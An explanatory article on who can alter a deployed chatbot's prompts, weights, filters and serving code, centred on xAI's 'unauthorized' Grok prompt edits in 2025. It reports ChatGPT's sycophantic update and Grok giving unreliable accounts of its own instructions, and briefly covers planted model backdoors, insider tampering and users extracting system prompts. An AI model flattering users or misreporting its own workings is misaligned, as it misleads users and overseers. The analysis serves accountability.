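# When an AI product changes without explanation: rogue employees, sanctioned edits and accidents

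## What can be altered in a deployed AI product, and who can alter it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok combines a large language model with ordinary software. The model consists of weights, billions of learned numbers used to predict what text comes next. The company adds written instructions, search tools, filters and the code that runs everything on its servers. The deployed model is the whole system that the public uses.

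Companies constantly alter deployed models, mostly for routine reasons and often without an announcement. Occasionally a product starts behaving in a way that alarms its users, and people ask whether one employee acted alone, management ordered the change, or it was an accident. In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed one such episode on an unapproved edit to the instructions of its chatbot Grok, and few people outside the company could check that explanation. How well anyone can check such a claim depends partly on which component changed. Far more people may be able to edit a model's instructions than to retrain it, and the two kinds of change leave very different evidence.

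### From question to answer

When someone asks a chatbot app, "Should my town add fluoride to its water?", the app puts a system prompt in front of the question before sending both to the model. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company has written for every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in the apps for Claude, Anthropic's model, supplies current information, such as the names of the company's products, and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually.

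The prompt is plain prose, which product engineers and the staff who tune the model's manner can normally edit. An edit can go live for every user of the app within minutes, and restoring the old text undoes it just as fast. OpenAI relied on this speed in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff changed the prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the problem. On the Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

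The prompt updates that Anthropic makes for its apps do not reach every user. Software developers who connect to Claude directly, through its programming interface, do not get them. The company also publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Someone who asked Claude about fluoride with search on might therefore get an answer based on a prompt the public has not seen.

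A user's question may trigger a web search, and the results are then added to the same text as the question, as notes the product has kept about the user and earlier turns of the conversation may be. The engineers who run the search and memory features control what is added, but anyone who publishes a page that the search finds can also affect it. Such a change takes effect as soon as the new code or page is live, without any change to the weights or the prompt. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's posts before answering on sensitive subjects, although it had no official instruction to do so. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company first adjusted the prompt and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. Ordinary code can also add instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's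 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI blamed a code update for returning old instructions to Grok for 16 hours that same month.

Removing text can do as much damage as adding it. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped code meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once from coding sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the code clear it again at every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and the bug was not fixed until 10 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

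The model then processes all this text using its weights. Changing the weights is slow and involves many people. To make a new version of ChatGPT's model, OpenAI starts from a base model, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then uses a set of reward signals to score the answers it writes. Training shifts the weights towards the higher-scoring answers, so whoever chooses the signals and their relative importance shapes the product's behaviour. Before launch, OpenAI runs test suites, has staff try the model, and trials it on a small share of users. The process leaves behind datasets, training runs, saved copies of the model and test scores.

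The people with normal access here are the researchers and engineers who run training. Outsiders can plant material on the public web, hoping a company will train on it, but Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that the data for later stages of training come mostly from private sources, so tampering there usually takes an insider. They worry less about someone altering the model's numbers directly, because crude edits worsen its measured performance and engineers can see the drop when they compare it with saved copies. It is harder to notice when someone trains an altered model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They recommend guarding against this with checksums, short codes computed from a file that no longer match if the file changes. A checksum can show that the file now running differs from the one on record, but it can't detect problems that were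 already in the recorded file.

A company that has kept the previous version of a model's weights can restore it in about a day, as OpenAI did, but removing one unwanted behaviour while keeping everything else is harder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours planted in models, calls complete removal an unsolved problem and says that defenders still cannot be sure a model is clean after a repair. Restoring an old copy helps only if the company knows roughly when the trouble began. The product's name doesn't show this, because a company can change the weights and keep the name. OpenAI announced such an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026), and developers could access the new version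 under a name ending in "latest".

Filters can still stop an answer from reaching the user. They are separate programs, often small models themselves, that screen questions and replies and can block either. Safety staff usually set them, and changing a filter or undoing the change is typically about as quick as editing the prompt. A filter that blocked every reply about fluoride would not alter the model's weights, but users might think the model had been trained to avoid the subject. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that insiders may work with versions that lack the public filters. Staff may therefore not notice the block, since an employee who tries the question at the office may get an answer that no customer could.

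The lowest layer is the serving software, which sends each question to a machine, does the arithmetic and picks each next word from the probabilities that the weights produce. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that arose in this layer without any change to the weights. In August 2025 a routing error began sending some questions to servers set up for much longer documents. It first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour. A separate misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and it sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

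Infrastructure engineers control the software that runs the model, together with people at the cloud and chip companies whose systems it runs on. A bad change is simple to undo once somebody has found it, but Anthropic took weeks to find the faults in one case, partly because they affected only some users. The routing was also "sticky", so a person whose first question went to the wrong server was likely to stay there and could keep getting poor answers while others got good ones.

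### Who counts as an insider

Most of this access belongs to insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. This includes current and former employees, contractors, vendors and repair staff. For a live AI product, a slightly narrower definition is more useful, covering anyone with legitimate access to the company's systems, including executives.

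CISA sorts insiders by state of mind. A malicious insider sets out to harm the organisation, for gain or over a grievance. A negligent one knows the rules and ignores them, while an accidental one makes a mistake, such as sending a document to the wrong address. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research overview, suggests that better training or procedures can prevent honest mistakes, whereas negligence should be addressed by improving employee engagement.

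An employee who breaks a rule in order to help does not fit neatly into any of these types. "Negligent" comes closest, but it is an odd word for someone who took great care over an unapproved repair. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, stress that the official US definitions do not require malice, and that harm counts even if the insider believed the act was righteous. A larger gap is that CISA treats the organisation as the victim, so a change that benefits the company or its owner at the expense of users hardly counts as an insider threat under its definition.

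How an employee could alter a product depends partly on seniority. Banerjee and Aarne observe that junior engineers have hands-on access to training data and weights, while executives often have the authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. Their main concern is secret loyalties, hidden dispositions in a model to serve a particular person or group, but the observation also applies to a one-line edit to a prompt. Outsiders generally find it hard to learn how many people at a company have each level of access. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report these counts to regulators, but confidentially, because details of insider safeguards could help a malicious insider.

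Software agents make it harder to count who can alter a product. AI companies already use models to help write their code, and Pistillo and colleagues argue, chiefly with government agencies in mind, that a model with authorised access should count as an insider too. CISA's revised insider guide, released in September 2026, does not classify models this way. Its new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

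### Approved or not, intended or not

A person's state of mind is hard to establish from outside a company, and often from inside it. It is easier to start with the change and ask whether someone with the authority to approve it did so, and whether anyone intended its effect. The examples below show the four combinations of answers at an invented company whose chatbot answers questions about fluoride.

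| | Someone intended the effect | Nobody intended the effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | The head of product signs off a prompt line that puts the national health agency's advice first. The answers change accordingly. | The head of product signs off a line asking for shorter answers. The chatbot stops mentioning safe doses. |
| **Not approved** | On a Saturday an engineer sees the chatbot recommending a dangerous dose for children, corrects the prompt and asks nobody. The answers improve. | An engineer pastes an experimental instruction into the live prompt, taking it for the test copy. Every answer about tap water becomes a warning. |

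A sanctioned change is one that has been approved, whether or not the company announces it. A change in behaviour is accidental if nobody intended it, even if it began with a sanctioned edit. A rogue change is one that an insider makes deliberately without the approval that the company's rules require.

By that definition, the Saturday engineer has made a rogue change, and so has a colleague who slips in a line to frighten people off fluoride. Both changes belong in the same square of the table because neither question concerns motive. Many people will find that harsh, but the company's rules exist partly because engineers who are sure they are helping are sometimes wrong. A reviewer might have noticed that the corrected dose was still too high. If the rules let staff make emergency repairs first and report them afterwards, however, the engineer's edit may be sanctioned.

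Real cases fit the squares less neatly. OpenAI approved the sycophantic update without intending the sycophancy, but some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because test scores were good and trial users responded favourably. In the spring of 2026, Claude users complained about what looked to them like a single vague decline. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, all of which it had shipped on purpose. Two did accidental harm. One of these introduced the bug that kept clearing Claude's reasoning. The other was a prompt line limiting the length of answers, which had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed it after four days, when a broader test showed a 3% drop in performance. The third change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut delays, knowing that answers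 would get slightly worse, and reversed the decision when users said they preferred the better answers.

### What changed, who changed it, who approved it

Attribution means establishing what changed in the product, who changed it and whether anyone with authority approved it. People tend to treat these as a single question, but evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

When a product changes without explanation, outsiders have the best chance of finding out what changed, but they can still get it wrong. During the ChatGPT episode, the software developer Simon Willison asked whether anyone had captured the system prompt before and after the first fix. Somebody had, probably by getting the chatbot to print it, and Willison published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The older prompt included an instruction to adapt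 to the user's tone. An OpenAI employee had already blamed the system message. Three days later, OpenAI gave a longer account that attributed the problem to training. Several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The prompt may also have contributed. Comparing the two versions showed that the wording had changed, but not how much of the flattery the older wording had caused.

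An investigator needs the company's records to find out who made a change, but those records usually identify only an account. The account's owner may have made the change, or it may have been an intruder with a stolen password or a software agent working under an engineer's login. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

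Inspecting a model cannot show whether the company approved a change to it. Two companies could run identical weights, prompts, filters and serving software, even though the head of product approved the latest prompt edit at one and an engineer made the same edit alone at the other. Their chatbots would answer questions in the same way, and neither questioning them nor inspecting the weights would reveal which company had approved the edit. Weights are also a poor guide to whether a flaw was intended, since Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up exploitable flaws from ordinary training, which makes a faulty model harder to distinguish from a sabotaged one. To learn whether a change was approved, someone has to find out what the company's rules required at the time, who had the authority to approve it, and whether that person did so before the edit went live or only after complaints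 came in.

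## The company's view: an employee broke the rules

Twice in 2025, xAI blamed strange behaviour in Grok on a prompt edit that management had not approved. One of the company's founders gave the first explanation in informal posts, and the company gave the second in a formal statement. Together, the explanations present such incidents as the result of someone ignoring the company's rules, to be fixed by restoring the old prompt and making the rules harder to ignore.

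### February: sources for Grok to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in the middle of February 2025, and within days its answers were embarrassing Musk, who had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Users posted screenshots in which it named Musk and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who ran engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it. The patch was a line in the prompt. According to Al-Sibai, in *Elon Musk's Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*, it told the chatbot to reply that, as an AI, it was not allowed to make that choice. So in the week of the disputed edit, xAI was openly fixing an awkward political answer by adding a sentence to the live prompt.

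Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users found another added sentence. According to eWeek, one of them asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. The list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots to a user known as Wyatt Walls.

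The line made Grok discard evidence from its searches but did not forbid it to criticise either man. That may be why Walls could still get a profane attack on both of them. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) describes reproducing the censorship once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". eWeek quotes him explaining that the employee "saw the negative posts on X". Babuschkin wrote that xAI had reverted the edit as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

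Babuschkin even counted the episode as a success, because xAI left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. However, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this line only kept Grok from reciting its instructions by accident.

It is less clear which rule the employee broke. eWeek reports Babuschkin as saying that code reviewers missed the change, and The Decoder reports that it slipped through a review before a larger update went live. Both outlets paraphrase on this point. If there was a review, it is unclear in what sense the employee acted without asking.

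An engineer can put a one-line edit into a bundle of other changes, submit the bundle in the ordinary way and never mention the line to a manager. A reviewer can then skim the bundle and approve it. In that case the employee followed the procedure, but without talking to Babuschkin, who wished the person "would have talked to me". Whether this counts as a rogue change depends on xAI's rules at the time. If they required only a code review, the edit was arguably a sanctioned one that a colleague had approved carelessly. If prompt edits also needed a senior person's agreement, it was rogue.

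The edit may also have gone live without review, and reviewers may have "missed" it because nobody had shown it to them. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked on X whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Another user replied that of course they could not, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. xAI's review log would show whether anyone reviewed the edit.

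The old answers returned only temporarily after xAI reverted the edit. By 13 April, The Decoder found, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X and instead called the question inconclusive, even when the reporter rephrased it. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of deliberate modification. If it was deliberate, and if management approved it, xAI had authorized a change with much the same result as the edit it disowned in February.

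### May: South Africa in answers about baseball

On 14 May 2025, the Grok account on X, which replies to users who tag it, began adding remarks about South Africa to answers on other subjects. When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, the bot gave them and then wrote a monologue about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists similar replies to questions about a wrestling match and about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

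Many replies began on topic and then turned to the claim that white South Africans face a genocide, which courts, journalists and human rights groups have widely disputed. Some did not endorse the claim. A reply to a question about the pitcher Max Scherzer's salary called the claim "highly debated" and then discussed farm murders and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". The subject was in the news because the US had just admitted 59 white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made such claims himself.

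The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted a statement on X late on Thursday 15 May. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) appeared at 9:50 p.m. Pacific time that day, so the company explained the edit within about 43 hours.

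VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints the company's full statement. xAI wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. (The company gave the time as "PST", but California was on daylight time, so local clocks may have read 4:15.) The edit directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values. It also said that its existing code review process for prompt changes had been "circumvented". That is a stronger word than any Babuschkin used in February, because it means that someone avoided review altogether, rather than that a reviewer missed a problem.

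xAI promised three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

Publishing the prompts went further than the openness Babuschkin had praised in February, when users had to coax the prompt out of the chatbot and could not be sure the copy was accurate. xAI created a public repository, grok-prompts, with the company's own text and a dated history of changes. It covers both the chat assistant and the bot on X. Staff updated it by hand, as Willison noted that July, so the published text could fall behind the live prompt.

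A repository also works only after the fact, since an unwanted edit can be live before anyone reads it. The promised check was the only measure meant to stop such an edit in advance, and xAI gave no details of it. Software that blocked edits until a second engineer approved them would be a real barrier, but a written rule telling staff to seek approval would be a weak one, given that somebody had just got round the existing process. The repository and the check applied only to the prompt, so neither would reveal or prevent a change to the weights or the search code. The monitoring team could in principle notice bad answers from any cause.

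### Where "rogue employee" came from

xAI did not use the phrase "rogue employee" in its statement. It did not even state outright that an employee had made the edit, though it implied this by promising to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

In May the phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok. A user asked the bot whether xAI had put it in timeout, and its reply included "Some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission on May 14". Marlow Stern, a writer at Rolling Stone, then asked whether the rogue employee was Musk. Grok responded with a joke that the boss would not need to sneak around.

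There is no sign that anyone at xAI wrote or checked these replies, and a chatbot's explanation of its own workings is weak evidence. But xAI owns the Grok account, and several news outlets treated its replies as company statements. CNN opened its story by reporting that Musk's company had blamed a "rogue employee", and further down quoted the phrase from Grok. NDTV's *A Rogue Employee Tweaked My Prompts* made the same attribution. Preston's *Grok's white genocide fixation caused by 'unauthorized modification'*, in The Verge, used xAI's wording in the headline, but the line beneath it said that xAI had now blamed a rogue employee for the second time.

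That "second time" refers to February, when the phrase "rogue employee" was already in circulation. Nolan's article for Fortune summarised Babuschkin as saying that a rogue employee had pushed the change, although none of the posts it quotes contains the word "rogue". By May, Engadget was also attributing the phrase to Babuschkin. The original posts were milder. In one that eWeek quotes, Babuschkin wrote, "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes." Grok may have picked up the phrase from such coverage or from users' posts, but nobody has shown where Grok got it.

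"Unauthorized modification" means that someone changed the product without approval. "Rogue employee" adds that one member of staff did it and, to most readers, suggests defiance or malice. xAI's formal statement would still be true if two people had made the edit together, or if a contractor had made it. It might even be true if an intruder had used an employee's login, though the repairs xAI promised suggest that it had its own staff in mind. Anyone testing xAI's explanation should test the company's own claim, which is narrower than the one in the headlines.

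### The case for believing xAI

There are good reasons to believe the narrower claim. xAI gave a start time to within minutes, which suggests that its staff had found the edit in a log. Anyone who had saved the bot's replies could also check whether the strange ones began soon after 3:15, and a company inventing a story would have been foolish to offer such an easy test. Many replies were deleted, which made the test harder, but users and reporters had already taken plenty of screenshots.

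An edit to the system prompt is also a plausible mechanism. Before xAI explained what had happened, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause. According to Platformer, they reasoned that someone would edit the prompt to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for the effect on the rest of the system. Platformer contrasts this with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Claude that Anthropic made fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge by finding and amplifying the parts of the model that represented it. An instruction about one political topic, placed in front of every conversation, could easily bring that topic into an answer about baseball.

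The clumsy result is also weak evidence that the edit skipped review. Anyone who had tried the new prompt on a few ordinary questions would probably have seen the problem at once, but a manager in a hurry could have approved the edit without testing it.

The replies stopped within hours, as one would expect if staff had simply restored the old prompt. Bloomberg Law reports that xAI reversed the change, although the company did not say when in its statement. xAI may have done more than restore the prompt. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the next day Grok seemed to work normally but refused to discuss this and other conspiracy theories.

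xAI also admitted things that did it no credit. It conceded that somebody had got past its review process, and by promising to close the gap it conceded that there had been one. In February it had owned up to a line that protected its owner from criticism. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Grok Grok*, a long and mostly scathing review of Grok 3, gives the company "serious props" for admitting that edit and reversing it quickly, when it could have denied that anything had happened. Mowshowitz did not believe the part about company culture. In his view, a company that lets newcomers push a prompt live on their own cannot excuse itself by saying that they are new.

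All of this supports xAI's account of what changed and when. It is much weaker evidence that the edit was unauthorized, since an edit ordered by an executive would have looked the same from outside. On that question, the May explanation depends on xAI's statement that it had investigated thoroughly.

### What xAI left out

xAI disclosed more about the February edit than about the May one, although the later incident was larger and brought a formal investigation.

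| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the edit | Users extracted it and Babuschkin confirmed it | xAI gave only its general purpose |
| Time it went live | xAI gave none | About 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, 14 May |
| Person responsible | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | xAI implied a member of staff |
| Motive | To help, after seeing negative posts | xAI gave none |
| How it got past review | Reviewers missed it, according to eWeek and The Decoder | Someone "circumvented" the process; xAI did not explain how |
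| Musk's part | Babuschkin denied any | The statement did not mention Musk |
| Sanction | xAI announced none | xAI announced none |

Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. Employers seldom name staff whom they discipline, and feelings were so strong that a named engineer could have faced serious harassment. xAI drew complaints in February even though it didn't name the employee it blamed. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused xAI's management of making the employee a scapegoat. The same caution might explain why the company did not answer when CNN asked whether it had suspended or dismissed the person.

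xAI's decision to withhold the text of the edit is harder to explain. A sentence or two of instructions need not identify anyone, and publishing them would have let outsiders test whether the same words made a model give the strange replies. The only public version came from Grok itself, which gave the alleged wording to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, and Platformer warned readers not to trust it. After a different incident in July 2025, the Grok account posted the three prompt lines it held responsible, so xAI had no general objection to releasing such material.

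Disclosing how the employee got past review is more delicate. A company might reasonably keep quiet about a weakness until it has fixed it. After that, a short description would do little harm and would help people judge the check the company has promised. The right fix would depend on whether the employee used emergency access, approved their own edit or persuaded a colleague to approve it without proper review.

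Willison noted that by July 2025 Babuschkin had deleted the post about the employee who pushed a change without asking. Its wording survives in a screenshot and in news reports.

Coverage up to December 2026 has not produced a fuller account. In May 2026, a year after the incident, PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* still explained the South Africa replies in the words of the original statement. By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

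Former staff have begun to talk about the company in court and before a city council. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) covers a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in California in June. Kim claims that the company's leaders targeted him because he tried to put guardrails on Grok's development. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that in October a former xAI engineer testified before the New York City Council about safety risks in Grok and about being dismissed. How xAI's leaders treated safety work is a different question from who edited a prompt one night in May 2025, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that it would not choose to publish.

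## The sceptics' view: the explanation is unproven and excuses nothing

In 2025, journalists, researchers and people at rival companies made two complaints about xAI's explanations, often together. They said that the public had no reason to believe an employee had acted alone, and that if one had, the explanation amounted to admitting that xAI had too little control over its own product.

Together, the complaints imply that xAI's explanation is either false or embarrassing to the company. They need different evidence, though. Proof that Musk ordered an edit would not show that xAI's review process was weak, because an owner does not need to bypass it.

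### The doubters

Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that xAI had not said who made the May edit. Newton concluded that it was probably "too late to give" AI companies in general "the benefit of the doubt". (The column discloses that Newton's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor of xAI.) Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, noted that this was the second "lone wolf move" (Grok's phrase) in a few months. Nitish Pahwa of Slate, quoted by Raw Story, thought the explanation "a little too tidy" given Musk's own rhetoric. PC Gamer's *Someone flipped a switch on Elon Musk's Grok AI* called it "basically the same excuse" as last time.

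Sam Altman, the chief executive of xAI's rival OpenAI, posted, "I'm sure xAI will provide a full and transparent explanation soon," and then imitated a chatbot drifting into South African politics. Neowin's *Altman mocks Musk's Grok AI over its sudden 'white genocide' obsession* reports that he was quoting the investor Paul Graham, who suspected that Grok's replies came from "a recently applied patch". Graham hoped he was wrong, because it would be bad if the people who controlled widely used AIs "editorialized on the fly".

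Altman and Graham both wrote before xAI had explained anything, so neither was judging its explanation. Altman was also in a long public feud with Musk, and his joke is evidence of little beyond that. Graham's guess was close to what xAI later admitted, that someone had changed the prompt.

### The owner's views

Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* makes the fullest case against Musk. Musk shared a video of white crosses beside a South African road, which the original poster had described as one for each murdered white farmer. "So many crosses," Musk wrote. When users asked Grok whether the description was true, it replied that the crosses stood for farmers of any race. The next day, Grok repeatedly brought up the subject in its strange replies.

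Some people had joked about who would be up at 3:15 a.m. in California, but Gizmodo points out that Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and it was early afternoon in Qatar. Gizmodo adds that Musk had a record of such interventions. In 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden drew 29 million impressions and Musk's own drew 9 million, Musk flew to San Francisco and demanded changes to Twitter's algorithm. Users soon saw a flood of his posts.

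The February edit fits the pattern even better, since it told Grok to ignore sources that criticised Musk by name.

All this is suggestive, but an edit that matches the owner's views is evidence against the owner only if it would be less likely under the other explanations. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that Musk ordered the edit and that an employee made it to please him. Under either explanation, they would expect the edit to suit Musk, perhaps nine times in ten. Seeing that it does should leave them thinking the two equally likely. Gizmodo acknowledges that there is no proof of Musk's involvement and that staff may have seen Grok correcting their boss and decided to help. Babuschkin gave nearly the same explanation for what happened in February.

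Other culprits are also plausible. VentureBeat raised the possibility that a disgruntled employee was making a statement, and the subject was very well suited to embarrassing Musk.

Grok's answers in May also matched Musk's views less closely than it first appears. Musk says that some South African politicians are actively promoting white genocide, while Grok mostly said that the claim was disputed. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck showed it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", it called the claim of white genocide "highly controversial" and set out what some people argue. UnHerd reports a theory that a developer noticed a surge of questions about South Africa and added an instruction to treat the topic as controversial without dismissing it, which the system then applied far too widely. That would explain the lukewarm tone. Golbeck likewise told the Associated Press,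 in an interview carried by Newsday (2025), that she thought someone had "hard-coded" the answer and "made a mistake so it was coming up a lot more often" than intended. Her reason, that Grok kept making nearly identical points when chatbots' answers normally vary, is a good argument for a deliberate instruction but doesn't help identify who wrote it.

Musk's location is almost no evidence that he ordered the edits. It shows that he was probably awake, but so were most people in Europe and Asia and any engineer working late in California. The Super Bowl story deserves more weight because it concerns Musk's actions, not just his opinions. It makes a direct order more plausible than it would be at most companies. But the Super Bowl order became public, and no comparable account of the Grok edits has surfaced.

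When Fortune asked Grok about the replies, the bot attributed them to an "instruction I received from my creators at xAI", according to *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025). By that night, after the company's statement, it was attributing them to a rogue employee instead. Neither answer is good evidence of who was responsible, and the first would be true whether the instruction came from Musk or a junior engineer.

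### No name, no evidence and the same story twice

The sceptics also object that xAI named nobody. That is weak evidence of a cover-up, because privacy and employment law can prevent an employer from identifying someone it has disciplined.

Even a single company may not be consistent about naming the employees responsible. In September 2010 Google publicly named an engineer it had dismissed for breaking its privacy policies, according to *Google fires engineer for violating privacy policies* (2010). The same year it declined to name another engineer, whose code had collected private data from home wireless networks. When EPIC, a privacy group, later sought the government's files on that case, Google argued that releasing the names of those responsible for the software would be an unwarranted invasion of their privacy. A company may therefore withhold a name out of legal caution, decency or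 self-interest, and outsiders can seldom tell which.

Naming the engineer would settle little, because the sceptics want to know who asked for the line, not who typed it. A named executive who vouched for the investigation would be more useful. DiResta compares the episode with one in 2024, when Google's image generator produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. The senior vice president in charge paused the feature, explained what had happened and apologised. xAI posted its May statement from the company's account, and Musk, who had loudly attacked Google over the images, had still not acknowledged Grok's replies when DiResta wrote.

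A better objection is that xAI gave no evidence, though it could have published a log with the names blacked out. It published its current prompts instead. On the first evening, the public could read that Grok should be "extremely skeptical" and should not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", but could not read the line that had caused the trouble. DiResta suspected that the new openness might be "transparency theater" and would end as soon as it embarrassed Musk. She wanted companies to keep audit trails for outputs and to disclose when they had adjusted a model by hand because of a news story, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision, the last of which a public prompt file cannot show.

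Even so, an explanation can be true when the company withholds the evidence that would prove it. Few companies publish their internal logs, and an honest company might see no reason to do so.

The repetition can support either complaint. A company whose excuse worked in February might well reuse it in May, but a company that didn't fix a weak review process after one employee got past it might also have the same thing happen again. The two stories also differed on how the edit got past review.

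xAI did not always blame its staff. When Grok produced hateful posts in July 2025, Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact, and the company blamed a code update. That is slight evidence against the idea that blaming an employee was a stock excuse, although a third rogue employee in six months would have been hard to believe.

### If the story is true

The second complaint applies even if xAI's account is true, so making it requires no inside information. Zvi Mowshowitz made it in February, and it was more serious by May, because xAI had known for 80 days that an edit to Grok's prompt could reach the public without senior staff knowing. Babuschkin had said in February that "the system is working as it should", as Nolan reported. Then someone got an edit past review again, this time on the bot that answers people in public on X.

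Two review bypasses in three months are harder to excuse than one, particularly when both involved political subjects that concerned xAI's owner. Most software companies let some engineers skip review in an emergency, and anyone with that access can misuse it, so a single bypass would not have proved that xAI lacked controls. xAI might have tightened controls on only one of the two products after the first bypass, but it has not claimed this.

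The second complaint establishes that xAI's controls failed, as xAI itself says they did, but it gives no reason to think that an executive was behind the edits. If anything, it weakens the first complaint, because the weaker the controls were, the easier it was for one employee to act alone.

### Google: one engineer and a room full of colleagues

Sceptics of such explanations can point to companies, such as Google, that blamed a few engineers and were later contradicted by their own documents. From 2007, the cars that took street-level photographs around the world for Google's Street View also recorded the locations of wireless networks. In April 2010 Google told data protection authorities that the cars did not collect "payload data", the contents of what people send over a network. On 14 May it admitted that they did, after a regulator in Hamburg asked to audit the data.

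Google's *WiFi data collection* (2010) says of the company's collection of payload data, "Quite simply, it was a mistake." It says an engineer working on an experiment in 2006 wrote code that sampled every kind of data broadcast over wireless networks. A year later the mobile team put that code into the Street View software, although the project's leaders "did not want, and had no intention of using, payload data".

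Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, at first refused to use its engineers as an excuse. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Chief Eric Schmidt Downplays Wi-Fi Privacy Row* quotes him as saying, "They work for us." About two weeks later, he told the Financial Times that an engineer had inserted the code "in clear violation" of the company's procedures and that colleagues had not detected it (Weintraub, 2010, *Google blames Wi-spy incident on rogue employee*). Within a month, Google's account had moved from an accidental change to a rogue one.

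The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated for about 18 months and released a heavily redacted report in April 2012. Google then published a version that hid only the names. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe*, the engineer had been open about what he was doing. In October 2006 he gave the whole Street View team a document explaining that the software would log payload data. He also told two other engineers directly, one of them a senior manager. His to-do list included discussing privacy with a company lawyer.

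The report, in a passage reproduced by Computerwoche, describes one engineer who checked the code line by line for bugs, another who modified it and five who installed it in the cars. Yet managers and other team members all told investigators that they had not known about the payload data. The managers said they had not read the document, which one senior manager had approved before it was written.

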